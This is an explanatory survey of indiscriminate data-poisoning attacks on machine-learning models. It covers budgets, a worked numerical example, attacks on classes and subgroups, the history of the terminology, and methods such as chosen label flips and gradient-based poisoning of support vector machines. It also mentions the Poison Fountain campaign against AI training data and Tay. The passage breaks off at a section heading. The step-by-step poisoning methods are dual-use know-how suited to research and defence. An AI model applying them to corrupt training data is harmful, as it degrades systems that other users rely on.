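# Indiscriminate data poisoning: attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and why anyone would use them

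## What is an indiscriminate poisoning attack?

In an indiscriminate poisoning attack, someone corrupts a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes more mistakes across the inputs it ordinarily receives. A spam filter poisoned in this way misclassifies more of everyone's mail, not only mail from one chosen sender. These are the oldest poisoning attacks in the research literature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, when others degraded a spam filter. Researchers have since designed similar attacks against linear regression, support vector machines (a classical method for separating classes with a boundary) and neural networks.

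### How a model learns, and where its data come from

A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, here "spam" and "not spam". To train it, the developer collects a training set of examples, sometimes millions, each labeled with the right answer. The model's output depends on numbers called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts these to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels.

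A model with a small loss on its training set can still give wrong answers on new inputs, so the developer also tests it on a hold-out set of trusted examples that were not used in training. The share of these examples that the model gets wrong is the test error. The whole procedure depends on the assumption that the training examples resemble future inputs.

Most models also need retraining from time to time because the world they describe changes. NIST gives the example of detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on signals from the running plant, since normal readings drift over the years. Anyone who can influence those signals has a chance to poison the detector each time it is retrained.

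Few developers can afford to gather and label all their data under controlled conditions, so they also use outside data, and the web is the most open of several sources. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, distinguish an attacker who sends corrupted samples directly to a collector from one who places them on web pages and waits for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to plant corrupted samples on the web at reasonable cost. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. Others contain periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy even if an editor soon reverts it.

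In January 2026, a project named Poison Fountain openly tried to poison AI training data through the web. It asked website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages for AI companies' scrapers to collect. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) quotes the organisers' statement that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", an aim that doesn't single out any particular input. Landymore left open whether many site owners would join and whether the companies could filter out the bad code.

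Users supply training data too. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversations, and it learned offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a case of poisoning in practice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds open datasets and commercial data vendors as entry points, and notes that nobody can check such large collections example by example. Federated learning is another entry point. Several participants train one shared model, and each keeps its data private and sends only its updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can therefore compute its updates from corrupted data that no one else sees.

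### Definition and budget

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Feeding misleading inputs to a finished model is called evasion. For example, NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks and others using deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. These attempts didn't change the model, so each person had to disguise their own input, and honest users got the same service as before. An indiscriminate poisoner acts during training and makes the model itself worse, so they don't need to alter any inputs afterwards.

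Poisoning attacks differ in the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail. A targeted attack concerns one chosen input or a small set of them, a backdoor attack concerns any input that contains a trigger known to the attacker, and an indiscriminate attack concerns the average. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, make this exact. They treat poisoning as a contest over one quantity,

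test error = (test examples the classifier gets wrong) ÷ (all test examples),

which the victim wants low and the attacker wants high. The attack is indiscriminate when the test examples come from the same distribution as the clean training data, in other words when they are a fair sample of what the model ordinarily meets. Change the test set and the aim changes with it. If it contains only pages from one website, which the attacker wants a fake-news detector to pass as real news, the same formula describes a much narrower attack.

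Indiscriminate attacks have other names. NIST calls them availability poisoning, because in computer security a system is available when its legitimate users can rely on it, and they can't rely on a filter that constantly makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues call them untargeted attacks. Usage is not settled, though. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves the term "availability attack" for cases where the attacker alters the entire training set, and treats indiscriminate data poisoning as a separate category.

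The standard measure of how much poisoned data an attacker can add is the poisoning budget, ε, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If an attacker adds 30 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, ε is 3%. The poisoned share of the whole set is ε/(1+ε), which here is 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. The two figures are nearly equal at small budgets, but at ε = 100% only half of the data is poisoned.

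The distinction matters when comparing studies, because some studies corrupt existing examples instead of adding new ones, and report the corrupted share of the whole training set. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, changed the labels of up to 20% of 8,000 training images. At 20%, there are 1,600 bad images and 6,400 clean ones, which is a budget of 25% relative to the clean data. Koh and colleagues never add more than 3%, arguing that real attackers may control only a small part of the data.

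### A worked example

A classifier simple enough to compute by hand shows how a few poisoned examples can do a lot of harm. Each input is a single number. The training set has 100 examples of a first class, centred at 0, and 100 of a second class, centred at 10. Both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Training computes the mean of each class and places a split halfway between the two means. The classifier assigns inputs below the split to the first class and inputs above it to the second.

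On clean data, the split falls at 5. A point is misclassified only if it falls more than 5 units, or 2.5 standard deviations, from its class mean towards the other class. About 0.6% of a normal distribution lies that far out in one direction, so the test error is about 0.6%.

Now the attacker adds ten false examples at the value 88, all bearing the label of the first class. That class has 110 examples now, and its mean becomes

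(100 × 0 + 10 × 88) ÷ 110 = 8.

The second class still has a mean of 10, so the split moves to (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. This is only half a standard deviation below the second class's mean, so the classifier mislabels about 31% of that class. It mislabels almost none of the first class, because 9 is 4.5 standard deviations above that class's true mean. If the two classes are equally common among new inputs, the test error is about 15%, roughly 25 times what it was before the attack. The budget is 10/200, or 5%.

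The result depends heavily on where the ten examples lie:

| Ten false examples at | Mean of first class | Split | First class wrong | Second class wrong | All inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 88 | 8 | 9 | almost 0% | 31% | 15% |
| 198 | 18 | 14 | almost 0% | 98% | 49% |

The budget is 5% in each of the last three rows. It limits how many examples can be poisoned but not how extreme they can be. In practice, the form of the data often restricts their values, since a pixel has a maximum brightness and a word count must be a whole number. The mean is easy to shift because, like a trained model, it minimises a loss. That loss is the sum of squared distances to the examples, and squaring gives a distant example far more weight than a near one.

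The damage is also very uneven. In the third row, the model loses accuracy only on the second class, and it does slightly better on the first class than it did with clean training data. An indiscriminate attack doesn't have to hurt every kind of input, as long as it raises the average error.

A simple check would catch this poison. The ten examples at 88 lie 80 units from the mean of their supposed class, even after shifting that mean to 8, whereas genuine members rarely lie more than 14 units from it. One check that Koh and colleagues study discards the points farthest from the centre of their class, and discarding the farthest tenth of each class would remove all ten. Ten false examples at 10 would not stand out by their value, but they would barely raise the error. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between effectiveness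 and detectability, in which the points that do the most damage tend to differ most from the clean ones.

### What the attacker knows and controls

To choose 88, the attacker in the example had to know how many examples the first class has, where both classes lie, and that the classifier splits at the midpoint. Cinà and colleagues divide this knowledge into three parts: the training data, the model together with its learning method, and the test data. Lu and colleagues use the same parts to grade indiscriminate attacks. Some attacks require knowledge of all three, others don't require the test data, which the victim often keeps private, and the least demanding require only the training data.

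Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, including the test set, because a defence should hold against the best-informed opponent. They concede that a real attacker might know less. Damage figures from such experiments therefore describe a bad case rather than a typical one. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model can still collect similar data, train a surrogate model to stand in for it, design the poison against the surrogate, and hope that the poison also works on the real model.

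Attackers also differ in whether they can add training examples, change labels, or alter examples the victim already has. Adding examples is the easiest to imagine, because the victim only has to collect data from a source the attacker can reach. Sometimes the attacker can supply an example but not choose its label. Security companies, for instance, accept suspicious files from anyone and label them with antivirus programs. The attacker is then limited to clean-label poison, which means examples whose labels look correct to a person. Altering the victim's existing data normally takes a break-in, so Lu and colleagues consider it less realistic. They make an exception for owners who alter their own data to stop anyone else from usefully training on it.

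### Two puzzles

General damage is easy to notice. A victim with a hold-out set would see the error in the worked example jump from 0.6% to 15% at the first test after retraining, and NIST judges that ordinary performance measures are usually enough to reveal this kind of attack. Khan and Abusaqer compared such an attack with a backdoor, using simple classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits. Random wrong labels on 20% of the images lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard linear method, from 90% to 83%. When they planted a backdoor at the same rate, with a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 90%, but the classifier put almost 99% of the test images with the square into the class they had chosen. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy to the wrong labels,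 so the attack was hard to notice there only because it had failed.

Discovery is a bigger problem for a poisoner than for most intruders. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* observes that the victim of a data theft often learns of it too late to intervene. Poisoned training data, however, has to go unnoticed to do harm, because a developer who sees the error in time can decide not to release the model. The need to avoid detection also rules out some attackers. A contractor who trains a model for a customer is in an ideal position to tamper with it, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that a model with visibly lowered accuracy would fail the customer's validation.

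It is also unclear why an attacker would choose an indiscriminate attack, since a targeted one seems more useful to them and probably takes less effort. A targeted attack can get a particular malicious file past a scanner, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it leaves no footprint at the level of the whole distribution. Raising the average error secures no particular outcome, and most of the extra mistakes affect strangers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that degrading a model across the board typically requires access to more of the training data than a targeted attack, for which a few well-chosen samples can be enough.

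## On which inputs does the attacker want the model to fail?

The test error that defines an indiscriminate attack can describe other poisoning attacks too, if the attacker is free to choose where the test examples come from. Suppose the victim trains a model f on clean data mixed with the attacker's poisoned examples. The attacker picks those examples to maximise

E[ loss(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

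E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Each x is a future input and y is its correct answer. Q is the distribution of inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate on Q.

| Attack | Q | What the attacker wants on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All the inputs the model ordinarily meets | (there are none) |
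| Class-oriented | Ordinary inputs of one class | Normal accuracy |
| Subpopulation | Ordinary inputs from one subgroup | Normal accuracy |
| Targeted | One chosen input, or a few | Normal accuracy |
| Backdoor | Ordinary inputs with the trigger added | Normal accuracy when the trigger is absent |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measures both target damage, the rise in error on the inputs under attack, and collateral damage, the rise in error on the inputs the attacker wants to leave alone. An indiscriminate attack has no collateral damage in this sense, because the attacker isn't trying to spare any inputs.

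Backdoors are unusual because inputs with the trigger rarely occur naturally. The attacker has to add the trigger each time they want an error, even a crude one such as a language model writing gibberish.

### A higher average error is not always worse

Because every error counts the same, an indiscriminate attacker does best to cause errors on the inputs where that is easiest. As the worked example showed, an attack can raise the average error without making the model fail on every input. A model whose error goes from 5% to 30% makes six times as many mistakes but still classifies 70% of its inputs correctly. Some descriptions of indiscriminate attacks nevertheless suggest that they spoil every answer. NIST writes of degradation "on all samples", and Cinà and colleagues write of wrong classifications for any test input.

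If a model chooses between two equally common classes, the attacker does the most damage by bringing it down to chance level, an error rate of 50%. A victim who finds that the model is wrong 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. More generally, if the error rate is e, the victim can reduce it to the smaller of e and 1 − e, which is largest at 50%. The last row of the worked example comes close to this. The model puts almost every input in the first class and is wrong 49% of the time, and reversing its answers would only change that to 51%. The victim needs some trusted examples to estimate the error rate, but a few dozen are enough to tell an error of 90% from one of 50%.

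With more than two classes, the victim can't fix an always-wrong model by simply reversing its answers. If there are ten equally common classes, each wrong answer rules out only one, and a random guess among the other nine is right 11% of the time. The victim can still repair the model if its mistakes follow a pattern. If it calls every cat a dog and every dog a ship, for example, a translation table restores the right answers. To do lasting harm, the attacker needs outputs that carry no information about the true class, such as the same answer for every input.

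### Attacks on one class

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) tried to make a network assign every input to one class that the attacker picks, which they call the supplanter. They assumed that the victim starts with a trained network and continues training it on a small, poisoned set of images.

To make a poisoned image, they start with a picture from another class, say a frog when the supplanter is "deer". They adjust its pixels to raise the network's score for "frog" and lower its score for "deer", then label the picture "deer". They reason that a picture with nothing deer-like in it forces the network to broaden what it classifies as a deer as much as possible.

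They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%, and it assigned 85.6% of the images from other classes to the supplanter class. Since Q is the whole ordinary distribution, this is still an indiscriminate attack, though the attacker also chooses which wrong answer the network gives. However, the continued training used a single poisoned image and no clean images to counteract its effect, so the result is a poor guide to what one bad image would do in a large dataset.

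Zhao and Lao's other attack targets a single victim class. They found that poison made from one class tends to disturb the others too, so they take the same number of images from every class and mislabel only those from the victim class. The remaining images, which make up nine tenths of the poison when there are ten classes, keep their correct labels. Zhao and Lao adjust these images to look even more typical to the network, which keeps the other classes stable.

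They tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with trucks as the victim class and "airplane" as the false label. The victim's retraining set had 1,000 images, half of them poisoned, a budget of 100%. They also tried two simpler attacks that change labels but not pixels. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Attack | Trucks | Worst-hit other class | Average of all ten classes |
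|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel all the poisoned images | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) | 14.9 |
| Mislabel only the trucks | 8.0 | 2.7 (dogs) | 0.3 |
| Zhao and Lao's attack | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) | 5.5 |

The strongest attack depends on Q. Mislabeling everything does almost three times as much damage on average as Zhao and Lao's method, but only about a third as much damage on trucks. An attacker would therefore mislabel everything to make the classifier generally bad, but use Zhao and Lao's method to stop it from recognising trucks.

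The careful attack also worked with less poison. On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, and the victim class lost 62 points. They found it harder to protect the other classes there, probably because the features of one class are difficult to separate from those of 999 others.

### Attacks on a subgroup

Classes are only one way to divide up the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose the subgroup to harm with any filter function, which returns 1 for inputs in the subgroup and 0 for all others. If the filter selects a single input, the attack is targeted, and if it selects every input, the attack is indiscriminate. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes these two extremes as the subject of most research, and the attacks between them as more realistic.

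An attack on a subgroup has to work on members that the attacker has never seen, because the attacker is aiming at a distribution instead of isolated points, as *Fragile Giants* (2024) puts it. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measured damage only on new examples. They point out that earlier researchers had made a model misclassify a chosen set of photographs of green cars without checking whether it also failed on other green cars.

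In this attack, the attacker can't see the victim's training data but has similar data from the same source. Sometimes the attacker picks a subgroup by its recorded features, such as age and race. Otherwise, they train a surrogate model and group the examples that it represents similarly. They then copy some examples from the chosen subgroup, give the copies the same wrong label and add them to the victim's data.

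In one test, the victim had 25,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and a large network already trained on other photographs. The attacker divided the images into 100 clusters. Fewer than 150 mislabeled images, a budget below 0.6%, raised the error on the worst-hit cluster by about 74 percentage points. Collateral damage averaged 1.3 points across attacks on the five most vulnerable clusters.

These figures come from the worst-hit clusters, so they don't describe a typical subgroup. The attacker also knew what type of network the victim used. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different type of network to form the clusters, the greatest damage was only about 17 points. Results on film reviews were weaker too. With a lightly retrained language model, the error in the worst-hit cluster rose by less than 5 points when the attacker added one false example for each real one. *Understanding Variation in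 Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* also found large differences between subgroups in census data, even with stronger attacks.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why so little poison can be enough. Suppose that n training examples fall into k separate groups and that the model's predictions for each group depend only on that group's examples. The smallest group has at most n/k members. An attacker who adds as many false examples to that group as it has real ones will change the model more often than not. With 25,000 examples in 100 groups, that takes at most 250 false examples.

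The same reasoning suggests why indiscriminate attacks can require many false examples. If each group has to be outvoted separately, spoiling all of them takes about as many false examples as there are real ones. The classifier in the worked example was much easier to damage because every answer depended on a single number, the split, and ten false examples could move it. Real models are somewhere between these two cases. In the experiments, some clusters resisted the attack, and none fell to zero accuracy even with two false examples for each real one.

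### Why targeted attacks pass an accuracy check

A victim who tests a retrained model on a hold-out set sees only the overall change in error. If s is the share of ordinary inputs that belong to Q, then

rise in overall error = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage.

For an indiscriminate attack, s is 1, so the attacker wants to raise the same error rate that the victim measures, and can keep it low only by doing less harm. If a targeted attack is aimed at one input among millions, s is practically zero, and the attack can succeed completely without visibly changing the model's accuracy. A backdoor attack can too, because a hold-out set of ordinary examples doesn't contain the trigger.

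Attacks on a class or subgroup are in between. Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a 51-point loss of accuracy on trucks adds about 5 points to the overall error, which a careful victim would probably notice. An attack on a subgroup with 1% of the inputs is much easier to miss. A 74-point rise in the subgroup's error adds only 0.74 points to the overall error, or about 2 points when combined with collateral damage of 1.3 points.

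Chance could easily hide a change of that size. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 random examples typically varies by about one point from sample to sample. The victim could test each subgroup separately, but would have to know which subgroups to test. And a subgroup that makes up 1% of the inputs would have only about ten examples in a hold-out set of 1,000.

A backdoored model passes an accuracy test, so even a contractor who has to satisfy a customer can plant a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues list several attacks of this kind in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.

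### How "indiscriminate" came to mean "availability"

The word "indiscriminate" originally had a somewhat different meaning. It comes from a classification of attacks by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Their main example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags signs of a break-in. They described attacks along three axes:

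- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, and an exploratory attack only probes the finished model.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns a particular input or a small set, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a very general class of inputs.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

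Barreno and colleagues called specificity "a continuous spectrum", which leaves room for the classes and subgroups that later researchers studied. They also kept it separate from the type of violation, so causative attacks, which are now called poisoning, come in four kinds:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Let one specific intrusion through | Make the system unusable for one person or service |
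| Indiscriminate | Let at least one intrusion through | Make the whole system unusable |

An indiscriminate integrity attack can succeed without causing a high average error. Barreno and colleagues called it indiscriminate because the attacker doesn't care which intrusion gets through. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 versions of an advertisement and needs only one to reach the inbox. If the filter stops the other 999, it is right on 99.9% of these messages, but the spammer still succeeds. Only the attack in the bottom right corner of the table matches the modern definition, because that attacker needs errors on a large share of inputs.

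*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), from the same group, made the distinction sharper. In its definition, availability attacks work "usually via false positives", which in a spam filter are legitimate messages classified as spam. An attacker might then care only about legitimate mail, and Q would exclude spam. In the paper's example of a causative availability attack, someone trains a spam filter to block either one particular message or normal mail in general.

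Later surveys kept the separate axes in their definitions but increasingly treated them as one. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli still say that attacks range from targeted to indiscriminate, but their summary of the field has only two kinds of poisoning. One violates availability by maximising classification error, and the other violates integrity by allowing later intrusions, for example through a backdoor. They also warn that some researchers use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" differently, to describe whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

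By 2022, "indiscriminate" and "availability" shared a heading in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Cinà and colleagues define the type of violation and the range of inputs separately, but review "Indiscriminate (Availability) Poisoning Attacks" as a single category. NIST's current classification also pairs the terms. It describes availability poisoning as typically causing indiscriminate degradation, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as violating integrity on a small set of inputs.

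The merger is convenient because most published attacks fall into the two matching corners of the table, but it leaves no obvious place for the rest. One of NIST's examples of availability poisoning is an attack on the industrial detectors described earlier. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. Under Barreno and colleagues' scheme, this is an integrity attack because it lets intrusions through, and the plant's operators may find that the detector works well in the meantime.

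NIST's definitions can also overlap. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' reliable access to a system, and an integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. Zhao and Lao's supplanter attack does both, because it ruins the classifier by making it give the attacker's chosen answer.

### Three hard cases

**Blocking one company's e-mail.** In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà and colleagues describe a dishonest company that floods a customer with spam mentioning a competitor's name. The customer's filter learns to associate the name with spam and starts sending the competitor's genuine messages to the spam folder.

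The competitor loses service completely, so this is an availability violation. It isn't indiscriminate, though, because Q contains only one sender's mail. Barreno and colleagues would call it a targeted availability attack, one of the two kinds that the merged terms leave out. It resembles a subpopulation attack more than an attack on a single input, since it has to work on messages the competitor hasn't written yet. If the competitor sends one in every 500 of the customer's messages, blocking them all raises the filter's overall error by only 0.2 percentage points. A spammer who used a wide range of ordinary words instead of one name could block legitimate mail in general, which would be an indiscriminate attack.

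**Harming one demographic group.** Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then attacked its predictions for Black women whose education ended with high school. Accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when they added two false examples for each real one.

They also attacked a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by about 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The model was given no information about age or race, so it must have picked up these differences from the images. Accuracy for the worst-hit group fell by exactly 40 points at each of three doses of poison, which suggests that the group had very few test images, so the 40-point figure is probably imprecise.

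An attack like this isn't indiscriminate, but if the victims made up 60% of a model's users, the average error would rise sharply and the results might look the same as those of an indiscriminate attack. The size of the group alone therefore can't distinguish the two. A more useful test is whether the attacker would be just as satisfied if the same number of errors fell on other people, as someone who only wants a bad model would be. By this test, the attack in the worked example is indiscriminate even though almost all the errors fall on one class, because the attacker wanted a high average error and didn't care which class suffered.

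So the victim can't always identify the type of attack from the damaged model. If a classifier fails on trucks, the attacker may have chosen trucks, or trucks may have been the class where accuracy was easiest to lower.

**Slowing a model down.** An attacker can also leave every answer intact but make each one take more time and energy to compute. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) does this by targeting specialised chips that save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many units in a neural network normally output zero for any given input. Sponge poisoning trains the network so that fewer of them do, which leaves the chip fewer multiplications to skip.

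The attacker needs a way to count the active units that a training algorithm can work with. An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a unit becomes active, and training algorithms need quantities that change smoothly. Cinà and colleagues therefore have each unit with output φ contribute

φ² ÷ (φ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. This is 0 when φ is 0 and close to 1 when φ² is much larger than σ. With σ = 0.0001, for example, a unit with an output of 0.1 contributes 0.99. During a small share of the training steps, the attacker rewards the network for a high total, while the ordinary loss keeps its answers accurate.

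The attack had the strongest effect on a large network trained on photographs of celebrities. Skipping zeros cut the network's energy use to 63% of the normal level before the attack, but only to 98% afterwards, so the network used about 1.6 times as much energy as before. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 77% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised energy use by 12% to 30%, depending on the network and the strength of the attack, and accuracy changed by less than two points either way. Cinà and colleagues measured energy with a simulator of the chip, not real hardware.

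Sponge poisoning affects every input, as indiscriminate attacks do. It also violates availability, since a slow model can be useless for trading or driving and can drain a medical device's battery. But it falls outside the definition of an indiscriminate attack used here, because the attacker maximises energy use instead of error. Cinà and colleagues also let the attacker alter the training steps, which poisoned data alone would not allow.

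Because accuracy stays high, a dishonest contractor could deliver such a model and pass the customer's test. The customer could also limit energy use, but a reasonable limit is hard to choose because energy use with the shortcut ranged from 63% to 77% of the full amount in the clean networks that Cinà and colleagues trained. An attacker who knows the limit can also weaken the attack to stay just below it.

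## How does an attacker find the data that do the most harm?

The easiest way to poison a dataset is to change some of its labels, such as by labeling a photograph of a shirt "sandal" without altering the photograph. This takes almost no computation, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker also alters the inputs, and finds the most harmful changes by calculating how they would affect the victim's training.

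### Flipping labels

Khan and Abusaqer picked training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. They tested three classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% | 10% | 20% |
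|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

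In all but one case, the drop in accuracy was smaller than the share of labels changed. Changing more labels didn't always do more damage, but Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Random flips are weak because they partly cancel out. If 20% of the trousers have wrong labels, spread evenly over the nine other classes, then 80% are still labelled "trousers" and only about 2% have any particular wrong label. A model that learns the general pattern will still give the right answer.

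An attacker can do more harm by choosing which labels to flip. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Every example contributes to the gradient, but some wrong labels change the step much more than others.

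El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, worked out the best flips for logistic regression. Their attacker can see the model's current parameters and can change a limited number of labels before each step. The model gives every class a score and picks the highest. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the step that the correct labels would produce.
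2. For each image within reach, find the class whose score this step would lower most. That class is the most harmful label for the image.
3. Work out how far the step would raise the true class's score relative to that label's score.
4. Flip the labels of the images where this figure is largest, until the budget runs out.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other set of flips within the budget opposes the honest step more strongly. The attack may still not be the most harmful one over a whole training run, because the best choice at one step can leave the attacker in a worse position later. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, chosen flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones, and changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

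They also found that an attacker can often do more harm with access to many labels than with the ability to change a large share of a few. Suppose one attacker can reach half of the labels and change a tenth of those, while another can reach a tenth and change half. Both change 5% of all labels, but the attacker with wider access has more images to choose from and is more likely to find very harmful flips.

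### The two-level problem

An attacker who can alter inputs has many more options, since even a small picture of a digit has 784 pixels. To choose among them, the attacker needs a measure of harm and a way to predict the victim's response. Researchers usually express this as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem:

choose P to maximise L(V, w\*),

where w\* is the value of w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w).

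D is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned examples, so D ∪ P is everything the victim trains on. The budget limits P to ε times as many examples as D. The model's parameters are w, and w\* is their value after training. L is the average loss of a model with given parameters on a given set of examples. V is a validation set of correctly labeled examples that the attacker keeps out of training.

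The lower line describes the victim, who fits a model to all the data without knowing that some of them are poisoned. The upper line describes the attacker, who wants this model to do badly on V. The attacker can influence w\* only through P, so for each change to P, the attacker has to work out the result of training again.

The validation set V stands in for future inputs. If V is a random sample from the same distribution as those inputs, the model's average loss on V estimates the expected loss that an indiscriminate attacker wants to raise. Attackers usually maximise the loss instead of the error rate because the loss changes smoothly with the model. A small change in the model often changes none of its answers, so the error rate stays the same and the attacker cannot use it to work out which way to move the poison.

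The attacker tunes P to one particular V, so the damage may be smaller on other inputs. Researchers therefore measure it on separate test data. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) did this for regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. The attacker altered the recorded answers in a training set of 100 real examples, with a limit on the total change, to increase the error on a validation set. The attack remained effective on the test data.

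The worked example with two classes of numbers shows how to find a harmful direction. Suppose the ten false examples all lie at a value v. The mean of the first class becomes v/11, and the split moves to 5 + v/22. By the chain rule of calculus,

change in error per unit of v = (change in split per unit of v) × (change in error per unit of split).

The first factor is always 1/22. The second depends on how many inputs lie near the split. When v is 10, the error rises at a rate of about 0.5 percentage points per unit that the split moves up, so raising v by one adds only about 0.02 points. When v is 88, the split is close to the bulk of the second class and the rate is 8.8 points per unit, so raising v by one adds about 0.4 points. Both figures are positive, so the attacker keeps moving the examples up.

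The first factor was easy to find because a simple formula gives the split. Most models have no such formula for w\*, and the main difficulty is calculating how the trained parameters would change if the poison changed slightly.

### Following the gradient through a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved this problem for a classifier whose training has a convenient structure. Training a support vector machine means finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, with a penalty for points inside the margin or on the wrong side. Points far outside the margin have no effect on the boundary, so its position depends only on the others, which are called support vectors.

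If the poisoned point moves very slightly, the same points usually remain support vectors and the boundary shifts smoothly. The mathematical conditions for the best boundary must still hold after the shift. This gives a set of linear equations, and solving them shows how the boundary depends on the poisoned point. The attack then takes these steps:

1. Copy an example from one class and flip its label.
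2. Train the support vector machine on the clean data and this point.
3. Use the equations to find the direction in which moving the point raises the validation loss fastest.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss barely rises.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the set of support vectors stays the same. With a straight boundary, the loss can keep growing as the point moves away, much as it did in the worked example, so the attacker must also limit how far the point moves.

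Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. Adding one image with a flipped label gave an error rate of 2–5%, which rose to 15–20% after the attack altered that image's pixels. For 7 and 1, the attack started with a 7 labeled "1" and straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1.

These figures come from individual example runs. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random samples, the results varied widely, which they attributed to the small datasets. They also assumed that the attacker controls the label. In spam filtering, the attacker would also face the problem of writing a real message with the calculated features.

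Following the gradient can also lead to a local peak, where every small move reduces the harm even though a very different point would do more harm. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation, which searches for the best solution overall, to the two-level problem for logistic regression.

### Tracing back through training

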